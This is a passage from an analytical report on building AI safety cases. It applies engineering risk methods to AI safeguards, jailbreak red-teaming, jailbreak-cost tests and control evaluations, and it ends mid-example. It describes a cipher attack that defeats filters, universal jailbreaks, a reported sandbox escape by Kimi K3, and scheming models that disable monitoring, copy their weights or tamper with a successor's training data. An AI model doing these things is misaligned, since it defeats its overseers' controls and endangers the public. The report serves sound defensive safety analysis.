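LOPA was developed after a 1997 conference on process safety, and the book that set it out appeared in 2001, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). Analysts consider one accident and one cause at a time. They estimate how often the cause, or *initiating event*, occurs, then list the layers of protection between it and the accident. They give each layer a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it does not work when needed. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by these probabilities gives the expected frequency of the accident.

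Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, works through the case of a tank that separates gas from liquid. A valve closes unexpectedly about once a year, and pressure builds up. An automatic shutdown system fails one time in 100, and a mechanical relief valve fails one time in 10:

**1 per year × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000 per year**

The pressure therefore gets past both layers about once in 1,000 years. When several causes can lead to the same accident, the analysts repeat the multiplication for each cause and add the results. LOPA uses the failure rates of individual controls to calculate each pᵢ in the safety case formula, R = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ.

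AIChE's *LOPA* credits a layer of protection only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer prevents the accident when it works as designed. Weekly review of a model's logs may be worth doing, but it cannot stop an attack that the model finishes in 15 hours, so it gets no credit in that scenario.

An independent layer shares no components with the other layers and does not depend on whatever caused the problem. Lundteigen describes how analysts treat a plant's ordinary control system, which runs the process and is not designed as a safety device. They give it no credit if it caused the problem, and otherwise assume it fails at least one time in ten. An AI safety case could treat a model's own good conduct the same way. If a scenario begins with the model trying to evade monitoring, the model's trained habit of following instructions has already failed and cannot count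 as a layer.

A layer is auditable if someone else can check that it exists and works. For an input filter, this would require records of which version ran, when it ran and how it performed in tests.

When an attacker can keep trying, a control's probability of failure "on demand" depends on what counts as a demand. If a filter misses one harmful request in ten, and attempts are independent, someone who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better. The writer should therefore count an attacker's whole campaign as a single demand and estimate how often the control fails against campaigns.

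### Working backward from the tolerable risk

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, approaches the same calculation from the other end. Engineers first assess the risk from the equipment itself. According to Johnson, in *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, they should do this independently of any countermeasures, which makes it a close match for inherent risk. They then decide what level of risk is tolerable. The ILO Encyclopaedia pictures the two as opposite ends of a scale, with the protective systems filling the gap between them. The gap is the *necessary risk reduction*:

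**necessary risk reduction = risk without protection ÷ tolerable risk**

In another of Lundteigen's examples, a tank would exceed its design pressure once in five years, and the operator will tolerate this only once in 10,000 years, so the operator needs to reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000. One protective system that fails at most once in 2,000 demands would be enough. Two independent systems would also be enough if one fails once in 100 demands and the other once in 20.

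The standard sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels. The lowest allows a system to fail between one time in 10 and one in 100, and the highest between one time in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Engineers regard anything better as unrealistic, and Lundteigen notes that some industries rule out even the highest level because they don't believe anyone can build and run a system that good. A safety case that credits a single AI filter with one failure in a million would claim more reliability than engineers will claim for purpose-built safety hardware.

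Feakins and colleagues see a potential counterpart to these integrity levels in the capability thresholds that AI developers set. The comparison is loose because an integrity level specifies how reliable the protection must be, while a capability threshold describes how dangerous the model is and usually leaves the required reliability unstated. A developer who worked backward from a tolerable risk would have to set that reliability requirement, and would then need separate evidence that the control meets it.

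### Three controls that can fail together

Suppose that a severe event would occur 0.2 times a year without controls, or once in five years, and that the developer has three controls. Each fails one time in ten. All of these figures are invented. If the failures are independent, the calculation is short:

- Probability that all three fail: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001
- Residual frequency: 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 a year, or once in 5,000 years

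The result depends heavily on whether the controls fail independently. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several controls at once. The most common way to allow for this is the *beta-factor model*. K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. Beta (β) is the share of each control's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. The model assumes that such a cause always defeats every control.

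Let β be a tenth. Each control still fails one time in ten, but the failures now divide into two groups:

- Shared failures: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. All three controls fail together this often.
- Separate failures: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for each control. All three fail by coincidence 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.000729 of the time.
- Probability that all three fail: 0.01 + 0.000729 = about 0.0107
- Residual frequency: 0.2 × 0.0107 = about 0.0021 a year, or once in about 470 years

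The residual risk is roughly eleven times higher than before, although each control is just as reliable, so testing the controls separately would not reveal the difference. Testers have to measure how often the second and third controls both fail on attacks that have already got past the first. That rate would be 1% if the controls were independent, but it is almost 11% in the example with shared causes.

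| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Probability that all three fail | Residual frequency per year | Once in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 | 5,000 years |
| 1% | 0.0020 | 0.0004 | 2,500 years |
| 10% | 0.0107 | 0.0021 | 470 years |
| 30% | 0.0303 | 0.0061 | 160 years |
| 100% | 0.1000 | 0.0200 | 50 years |

Adding controls of the same kind does little once common causes account for most of the residual risk. A fourth control, as reliable as the others and with the same β of 10%, would lower the residual frequency by only 6%, whereas halving β to 5% would lower it by 45%.

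The bottom row shows the risk that remains if the developer credits only one of the three controls. LOPA gives this figure when the layers depend on one another, because it gives no credit to a dependent layer. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis*, a journal article, calls this pessimistic when a layer is only partly dependent, and calls assuming independence too optimistic. In the example, the results of the two approaches differ by a factor of 100, and the beta-factor model gives a result between them.

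Engineers usually choose β with a checklist. The IEC 61508 checklist has 37 questions about, for example, how far apart the devices are and whether they use different technology. Rausand and Lundteigen report that it produces values from 1% to 10% for sensors and for the devices that carry out the protective action, such as valves. A β of 10% is therefore at the top of the range for that hardware. An older checklist, published by Humphreys in 1987, gives values from 0.1% to 30%. Critics of the IEC checklist find some of its questions ambiguous and its scores unexplained.

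None of these values carries over to AI. The model was originally meant for identical devices, and an input filter has little in common with a person reading logs. The model also ignores causes that defeat two controls out of three. The larger difference is that an attacker has every reason to look for a weakness that AI safeguards share, whereas corrosion damages valves without intent. A developer who picks 10% for lack of a better estimate should show how the conclusion changes at 30%.

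### How engineers get independence wrong

Even in the fuel industry, where LOPA is routine, analysts often claim that their layers of protection are independent without showing it. After the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, the country's safety regulator asked for a review of analyses from sites that store petrol and similar liquids. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of them. Many did not show that their layers were independent, and the same level gauge or control computer often appeared to serve more than one layer. Analysts usually assumed that a gauge, or an operator responding to an alarm, would fail one time in ten, a figure they took from a standard without giving evidence that it held at their site.

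In one analysis of tank overfilling, the analysts listed failure of the tank gauging system as a cause and credited alarms from the same system as protection. They also multiplied the risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for fire alarms and emergency procedures, cutting their estimate tenfold. Reviewers of the analysis thought neither factor should have counted. An AI developer would make a similar mistake by crediting its reviewers' training separately from the monitoring those reviewers do.

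Chambers and colleagues worked from documents and did not inspect the sites, so some of the layers may have been better than they looked on paper. In most of the analyses, the analysts also recommended stronger protection. The review is still a warning to AI developers, who have much less experience of how their controls fail.

### What AI controls have in common

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common cause into a *root cause*, such as a design error, and a *coupling factor*, the feature that exposes several devices to it. Coupling factors include shared software, staff, procedures and location. Developers can look for these in an AI system before anything goes wrong.

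Using similar models to do the work and to check it is an obvious coupling factor. If a developer uses one language model to review another's code, and both learned from much the same data, the reviewer may miss the same flaws the first model missed. In the extreme case, a model reviews a copy of itself, and whatever led one copy to misbehave could lead the other to approve. Ordinary software has the same weakness, since two computers running the same faulty program will make the same mistake. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapted the beta-factor model to software in digital control systems, and stressed the need to identify features specific to software. An AI version would have to cover training data, base models and prompts.

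One attack can also defeat several filters. Suppose a developer screens requests with an input filter, trains the model to refuse harmful ones, and screens the answers with an output filter. An attacker writes in a cipher that the model can decode but the filters cannot, and asks for the reply in the same cipher. Both filters fail for the same reason. The model's refusals may fail too if the developer trained them on the same kinds of examples as the filters.

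A single configuration error can open a path around several controls. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) describes how Moonshot AI's model used a configuration flaw to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated test environment. No direct harm followed. The incident involved one barrier, but other controls often rely on it. For example, a monitor that watches only the test environment would miss whatever the model did on an outside computer.

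Theft of the model's weights defeats the most controls at once, because it bypasses every control that runs on the developer's own computers. If a safety case lists ten such controls, a single security failure could defeat all of them.

The standard defenses against controls failing together are to separate them and to make them different. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes redundancy and diversity among the controls that a safety case for a whole system should justify. A developer might use a monitor built on another company's model, or have different people configure a test environment and its alarms.

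Diversity can make individual controls less reliable. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid it because a more complicated system makes maintenance errors more likely. A monitor from another company may also be weaker than the developer's own best model. Diversity can still reduce the chance that every control fails. If the three controls in the example each failed 15% of the time instead of 10%, but β fell from 10% to 2%, all three would fail together 0.6% of the time instead of 1.1%.

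### Why an old failure rate does not fit a stronger model

A stronger model can raise both f, the frequency without controls, and p, the chance that the controls fail, along with the severity of the harm. Estimating the terms of the residual risk formula separately, by updating f for a new model but keeping p from the last safety case, can therefore understate the residual risk.

Suppose a new model doubles the frequency without controls from 0.2 to 0.4 a year, and each control now fails 20% of the time instead of 10%. If β is still 0.1, all three fail together about 2.6% of the time, and the residual frequency is about 0.0103 a year. A writer who updated only the inherent risk would report 0.0043, less than half the true figure.

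A control's clean record can mislead even more than an outdated rate. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyber tasks on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. A few months later, closed models, available only through the developer's service, began to solve some of the tasks. Kimi K3, whose weights are public, now has too. If no model escaped a test environment in 2025, the reason may be that models could not yet carry out the full sequence of steps an escape required. In that case, a developer who credits the environment with preventing escapes has mistaken low inherent risk for a strong control.

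Greater capability doesn't always make controls worse. OpenAI's Astra resisted jailbreaks better than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol, and a better model can also be a better monitor. Capability also affects some controls more than others. Disconnecting a computer from every network should work about as well against a strong model as a weak one, while a monitor that reads the model's explanations of its own actions depends on how convincingly the model can lie. A safety case should name the model against which each control's failure rate was measured. The developer should measure these rates again for the next model, starting with the controls that a more capable model could outwit.

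### Lowering capability or adding controls

The ISO/IEC guide's order of preference favors lowering a model's capability over adding controls when a developer can do either. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide to the standard, likewise describes protective systems as one way of dealing with hazards and gives primary importance to other means, such as inherently safe design.

Feakins and colleagues apply this order to AI safety cases. A developer should first try to eliminate the hazard, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and finally name someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk or pay for more protection. The developer should also record each step. In their sketch of a safety case, the argument for each hazard covers development, deployment and the period after release.

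They also disagree with Bowen and colleagues that one sound argument is enough for a safety case. They argue that engineers keep evaluating a safety-critical system until they retire it. By their reasoning, a developer with good safeguards still has reason to ask whether the model needed the dangerous ability at all.

Feakins and colleagues' example of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons shows how hard elimination can be. Models learn about these weapons from their training data, and Feakins and colleagues say that developers cannot remove this knowledge completely because there is so much data. Their example therefore moves on to training the model with human feedback, and then to teaching it to reason about safety rules before it answers. A developer who cannot remove all the material on weapons may still reduce risk by removing the part that would help a novice most,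 and should say how much that reduced the risk before turning to refusals.

The main argument against removal is that many dangerous skills are also useful. Network defenders, for example, need to find the same flaws as attackers. Controls let a developer give vetted defenders abilities that it withholds from everyone else, as OpenAI has done, whereas removing a skill denies it to everyone. Controls are also easier to adjust when they turn out to be too strict. But removal leaves fewer things that can fail together. A developer who keeps the weights private can reasonably combine the two, removing skills with few legitimate uses and controlling access to the rest.

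### Open weights and the Moonshot case

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up most of that choice, because users can run the model without the developer's other controls and, as Bowen and colleagues showed, can easily remove its refusals. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, reports that "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models modified to stop them refusing, have almost no guardrails. Publication therefore disables most of the developer's controls at once, as theft does, but the developer chooses it and knows about it in advance.

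Kimi K3's safeguards were weak even before anyone modified the model. According to NIST, the US standards agency, British and American government testers found that the safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The model's lower ability limited the risk more than its safeguards did. On AISI's simulated network The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The license offers little more protection because it permits people to modify and redistribute the model, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

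For its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to lower the capability itself. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company announced the cuts in October 2026, amid growing fears that AI would speed up hacking. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for Kimi K3.

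Moonshot followed the engineers' order of preference, but the effect was small. If successful attacks fell in proportion to the score, the removal would cut their frequency by about 10%, whereas one working control in the invented example cuts it by 90%. The new model also scores far higher than Kimi K3, so its release gave the public a much stronger hacking tool. This may be partly because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding.

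The removal may also have been incomplete. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as Kimi K3's base with different later training. If so, cutting material from the later stages would leave in place whatever the base had already learned about attacks. A safety case for this release would need to show how the model scores after further training on cyberattack material, because its users are free to do that training. It would probably take more data, money and skill than removing refusals, particularly with a model of nearly three trillion parameters, but a government or a large criminal group could manage it.

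The same reduction in capability prevents more harm in an open model than in a closed one. Suppose the developer in the invented example reduces the model's capability enough that the frequency of severe events without controls falls from 0.2 to 0.1 a year. If the model stays behind its three controls, the residual frequency falls from 0.0021 to 0.0011, which prevents about one severe event every thousand years. If the developer publishes the weights and users discard all three controls, the frequency falls from 0.2 to 0.1, which prevents about one every ten years.

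## Testing safeguards against human misuse

As long as a developer keeps a model's weights private, users can reach the model only through its safeguards. A safety case then needs an estimate of how often those safeguards fail against people trying to misuse the model. Most of the evidence comes from a *red team*, testers who try to make the safeguards fail. A red team can report how many jailbreaks it found and how long each took. Whoever writes the safety case still has to work out what those results imply about real attackers, who differ from the testers in number, skill and persistence.

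### What AISI asks developers to show

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions. A usage policy that forbids malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful output, some keep attackers from reaching the system at all, and some keep the others working over time.
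3. Gather evidence, for example from red teams, fixed sets of test requests and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of it or check what the developer collected.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement, and let third parties criticize the reasoning.

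The principles don't cover theft of the model's weights, which needs its own argument. They also don't specify how much evidence is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this question with a worked safety case, which AISI staff wrote with outside researchers. The case covers which measurements of a safeguard matter and what thresholds a developer could set on them.

### From red-team effort to residual risk

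*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats safeguards as a source of delay. Attackers who have to spend time getting past safeguards make slower progress, and some will give up before they succeed.

The attacker in the example has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A project counts as a misuse attempt only if it takes more than two weeks. The hypothetical developer uses refusal training, input and output filters, identity checks, account bans, cash rewards for reported jailbreaks, and daily updates to block newly discovered jailbreaks.

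The developer first measures how long the safeguards delay misuse. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests covering the stages of an attack, and each red-team member tries to get them answered, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted model's answer). Each tester's results form a curve relating hours spent to requests fulfilled. Constant bans would interrupt this work, so instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds a time penalty. A second red team sets the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

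Next, the developer calculates the risk:

**R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after investing time t. Experts estimate all of these, using capability tests to judge how much an unrestricted assistant would raise p(t). The developer calculates R with no assistant, with an unrestricted assistant and with a safeguarded one. Only p(t) changes. (The printed formula for the case with no assistant contains the curve for the unrestricted one, apparently by mistake.)

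The red team's results enter through a second equation:

**p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)**

An attacker who makes Q useful requests a day needs r/Q days to make r of them. Safeguards add E(r) days, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success later.

Suppose ten novices a year make an attempt, and for each day of useful help they need two more days to get past the safeguards. A novice with 90 days then gets only as far as one with 30 days and an unrestricted assistant. The figures in this table are invented.

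| Time the novice will spend | Share of novices | Chance of success with no assistant | With an unrestricted assistant | With a safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 270 days | 10% | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| **Successes per year, all novices** | | **0.035** | **0.41** | **0.08** |

In the formula for residual risk, f is 0.41, and p is about 0.2 because the safeguards prevent about four-fifths of the successes. Clymer and colleagues report the result as marginal risk, the amount the assistant adds to the risk that exists without it. Here that is 0.045 successes a year.

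### The assumption that matters most

The calculation depends most on the assumption that real attackers need at least as much time as the red team did to get past the safeguards. If someone publishes a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on almost any request, E(r) falls to nearly zero for everyone who finds it. In the example, successes would rise from 0.08 to 0.41 a year with no change to the model or its users.

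The estimate of how long attackers are willing to keep trying matters almost as much and is harder to check. If novices were willing to spend three times as long as the experts guessed, the safeguarded assistant would also allow 0.41 successes a year.

Clymer and colleagues make other assumptions that may be false, but they think a developer can set each one conservatively. For example, they assume the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. An assistant that made weapons projects look easier might also increase the number of people who try. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but they think it is generally better than having no model.

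To guard against a sudden jailbreak, Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer keep testing after release and commit to bringing the risk back down within one month of seeing it rise toward the threshold, by restricting access if nothing else works. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak appearing partway through a deployment. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to finish their projects.

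This reasoning suits a biological weapons project that takes months, but not most cyberattacks. The fastest model in AISI's tests typically broke into a hardened network in less than a day, so an attacker with a working jailbreak could finish long before a one-month deadline. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

### What a run of failures proves

A red team may try hundreds of attacks without success. If each attack independently has probability q of succeeding, the chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate, which is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 failed attacks, the upper bound is about 1%, because if the success rate were 1%, all 300 attacks would fail only about 5% of the time.

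Even at 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

| Failed attempts by the red team | 95% upper bound on success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

A developer who wants to claim a failure rate of one in 10,000 per attempt therefore needs about 30,000 attempts without a success. The earlier calculations for layers of protection count an attacker's whole campaign as a single demand, so a developer who uses them needs to test many campaigns instead. If ten skilled testers each spend a month attacking the safeguards and all fail, the upper bound on the success rate of a similar campaign is still 26%.

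All these figures rest on a weak assumption, that attempts are independent. A red team that sends 300 variations on one idea learns little more than whether that idea works. Real attackers also learn from each refusal and share what they find. If 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of discovering a universal jailbreak, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will, and others can use it if the finder posts it online.

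A model's average refusal rate does not show how likely a particular attack is to work. Astra had a 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, for example, but some attacks may nearly always fail and others nearly always succeed. In that case, an attacker only has to find one that succeeds and can then reuse it.

Finally, the bound applies only to attacks like those the red team tried. However many of these attacks fail, the developer cannot use the results to estimate how often methods the team didn't think of would fail. If the red team finds no successful attack, the developer can report how much effort went into the search, but cannot conclude that no successful attack exists.

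### Comparing testers with attackers

A reviewer can judge how far a result applies by comparing the test with the attack in the risk model.

| Assumption | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|
| The testers are at least as skilled as the attackers | Whether the developer hired people with a record of breaking safeguards, and whether they gain from succeeding |
| The testers had enough time | Whether anyone kept trying for as long as a determined attacker would, including after release |
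| The testers had the same access | Whether they had the same tools, money and information, including jailbreaks posted online or sold on black markets |
| The targets cover the threat | Whether the test requests include every stage of the attack, and whether the people who built the safeguards had seen them |
| Repairs come quickly enough | Whether the developer usually fixes a break in less time than an attacker needs to exploit it |

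Financial incentives can raise or lower testers' effort. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a wage plus a bonus for breaking the safeguards, and replace those who do much worse than the rest. They would not hire anyone who owns shares in the developer, because such a tester might profit from a launch that a successful attack would delay.

A red team's results can be much stronger evidence about some attackers than about others. Skilled contractors given a month may well outperform a novice working alone, but a government could assign more hackers for longer. A safety case that covers both kinds of attacker needs a separate estimate for each.

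How quickly a jailbreak is repaired depends partly on which ones a developer fixes first. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for jailbreaks that get around the cyber safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model. Reviewers score how much capability a jailbreak gives attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets the lowest rating. The scale would help a developer estimate how serious a jailbreak is, but it does not measure how many remain undiscovered.

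### Safeguard tests in 2025 and 2026

AISI's red team has usually reported how long it took to break a model's safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the team, reported that this time had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours for some models in six months, although the team had still broken every system it tested. Davies also reported that safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours to break, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. UKTN (2025) put the overall improvement at roughly 40-fold. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had taken about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

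Seven hours is a large improvement but a short delay for an attacker with months to spend. In Clymer and colleagues' model, an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak does the work once and can then ask as many questions as they like. If novices could break the safeguards in seven hours, as AISI's experts did, the safeguards would prevent few long projects. The protection comes from novices being much slower, and from bans and repairs that force an attacker to start again.

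*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a technical report from the nonprofit FAR.AI, measures the effort in dollars. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions, using software that combined more than 60 known techniques into a large pool of attacks. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The table shows the estimated cost of finding a universal attack.

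| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

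The exact prices depend heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber. This differs from the figure in the table, probably because the announcement divides total spending by the number of jailbreaks found, while the table estimates what an attacker would spend to find the first one. The ranking is more dependable, since it stayed the same when FAR.AI varied the settings. With no jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of 180 technically specific harmful requests at least once when the testers asked each one ten times, while Claude Fable 5 answered none.

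FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, so it used the rule of three to set a lower limit on the cost of finding one, which it reported as "over $14,200". It concludes with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much to find one, if one exists. The statistics support this only for an attacker who draws from the same pool of attacks with the same software. FAR.AI deliberately left out whole categories of attack, and found that expert effort increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. Even without these caveats, the limit is less than half the $30,000 that a novice in Clymer and colleagues' example might have.

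The biology results for Grok and Gemini need particular caution because FAR.AI's automated grader may have failed to recognize universal jailbreaks. The grader missed about 24% of the successful attacks that human reviewers identified, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of the successes of an attack that worked on every biology request, that attack would score only about 67%, below the 75% required to count as universal. FAR.AI argues that such errors do not change its comparisons between models, which seems right for the large differences in the other columns.

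Test results can depend heavily on who tests a model and how. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests. The two results are compatible because OpenAI was measuring one safeguard, while FAR.AI was attacking the complete system. A safety case that cited only FAR.AI's result would make the model look much safer than one that cited only OpenAI's. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks extends to longer exchanges, based on testing by its staff and outsiders.

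### How Anthropic reached "very low but not negligible"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows how a developer combines such evidence. One section concerns people with limited resources who might use its Claude models to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic concludes that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk in this area is "very low but not negligible."

Anthropic argues that its weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, would give attackers little help even with full access, but for stronger models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, it relies on safeguards. Part of the evidence for this division comes from trials in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for those with an unrestricted Sonnet 4 and 63% for those with an unrestricted Opus 4. Every plan in the Opus 4 group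 still had critical errors.

The score with Opus 4 was 2.53 times the internet-only score, below the 2.8 times threshold Anthropic had set for stronger protections. Anthropic added the protections anyway because it could not rule out that they were needed. It did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6, and admits significant uncertainty about how much its stronger models would help a real attacker. The estimate of residual risk therefore depends mainly on the safeguards.

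Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks that leave the quality of the model's answers intact. Its main defense is a set of classifiers that check requests and answers as they occur and block dangerous ones. Several other measures are meant to find and repair weaknesses in the classifiers:

- A bug bounty pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. More than 100 hackers a month have taken part on average since May 2025.
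- Contractors search the internet, including the dark web, for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.
- Staff choose a response to each jailbreak according to how widely known it is, how well it works and how a fix would affect legitimate users.

The top bounty reward is more than a novice with $30,000 could pay, so a hacker who wants money has reason to report a jailbreak to Anthropic instead of selling it to such a buyer. Anthropic recognizes that the bounty would be less effective if universal jailbreaks sold for more elsewhere.

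Anthropic's main evidence is that, between May 2025 and the report, it learned of no public universal jailbreak that defeated these classifiers. The contractors found none in private forums either, though Anthropic notes that they may have failed to get into the right ones. Hackers and outside red teams did find some jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent. It infers that effective public jailbreaks are rare.

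In an earlier analysis, Anthropic had expected such jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. How much protection that gives depends on how attackers work. Someone who needs help every week for months would keep losing access, but someone who could get a complete plan in one session would need a jailbreak on only one day. If each day had an independent one-in-ten chance of an available jailbreak, the chance of at least one such day in a month would be 96%. Anthropic considers sustained help far more useful to an attacker, but has no confident view on whether a single session could be enough.

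Other parts of the argument are also uncertain. Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that it learned about privately. It is somewhat reassured by limited tests in which most jailbreaks made the model's answers worse, but FAR.AI cites newer research suggesting that this effect disappears as models become more capable. The bounty program uses only eight biological questions, so a failure to find jailbreaks there would be weak evidence that the safeguards work on other requests. In May 2025, Anthropic also planned to use more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreaks after the fact. By February 2026 it had lowered the priority of this work because the results were not useful enough, so it depends more on hackers and contractors to learn of jailbreaks.

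The argument also requires the classifiers to be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Some customers are also exempt from the classifiers by design. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and government users with security clearances and a few hundred other people also have them. Anthropic checks these customers and thinks an attacker is unlikely to get in through them, but the risk grows as it grants more exemptions.

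Anthropic gives no figures for the number of people who might try, their chance of success or the expected damage, so readers cannot recalculate its "very low" risk estimate from the evidence. The evidence does support a narrower claim, that for most of a year a well-funded search found few universal jailbreaks and none in public. To conclude from this that the risk of catastrophe is low, one must also judge that would-be attackers are few and need sustained help. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that it had disrupted attempts at misuse, including biological misuse, since December 2025. That report covers only the attempts Anthropic detected, while residual risk depends most on those that got past both the classifiers and the people looking for them.

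## Testing monitoring and containment against the model itself

When the concern is harm that the model starts itself, red teams testing safeguards have to act as the model instead of as a criminal or a hostile government. They test monitoring, which reviews the model's activity to detect harmful conduct, and containment, which sets technical limits on what the running model can reach or change.

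A *control evaluation* tests whether monitoring and containment would still prevent harm if the model were trying to cause it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the usual form, in which a human red team controls every model in the scenario except those the developer trusts, and tries to cause a safety violation despite the monitoring and containment. The share of attempts that succeed is an estimate of p, the chance that the controls fail, in scenarios where the model is the attacker.

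### Assuming the worst about the model

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers assess a system under stated operating conditions and usually consider harm from its intended use, not from adversarial use. A model that tries to defeat its developer's controls is an adversary inside the system, so a control evaluation is more like a security test than an aircraft certification.

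Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, set out how the assumption fits into a safety case. They define *scheming* as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. A scheming model might disable its own monitoring, copy its weights to computers it controls, or tamper with the training data of its successor. It could do all of these inside the developer's own offices, before any release. They divide the risk into three factors:

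**P(harm from scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(it causes harm, if it does)**

A developer with a weak model can argue that the first factor is low. In an alignment argument, the developer claims that the second is low because the model's goals are close enough to the intended ones. In a control argument, the developer claims that the third is low, and the testers assume the first two equal 1.

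Balesni and colleagues gave alignment only a supporting role because they thought the science behind it was too immature for a safety case to depend mainly on it. They also expected any numbers put into the formula to be badly calibrated, and offered it mainly as a way to organize the reasoning. Alignment has not become much easier to rely on since. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, August 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the company's unreleased models as showing "various degrees of misalignment."

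The consequences of an error depend on which of the two arguments is wrong. Suppose a model is able to scheme and to do serious harm. To use invented figures, the developer believes there is a 2% chance that it will scheme and a 5% chance that the controls would fail to stop it if it did.

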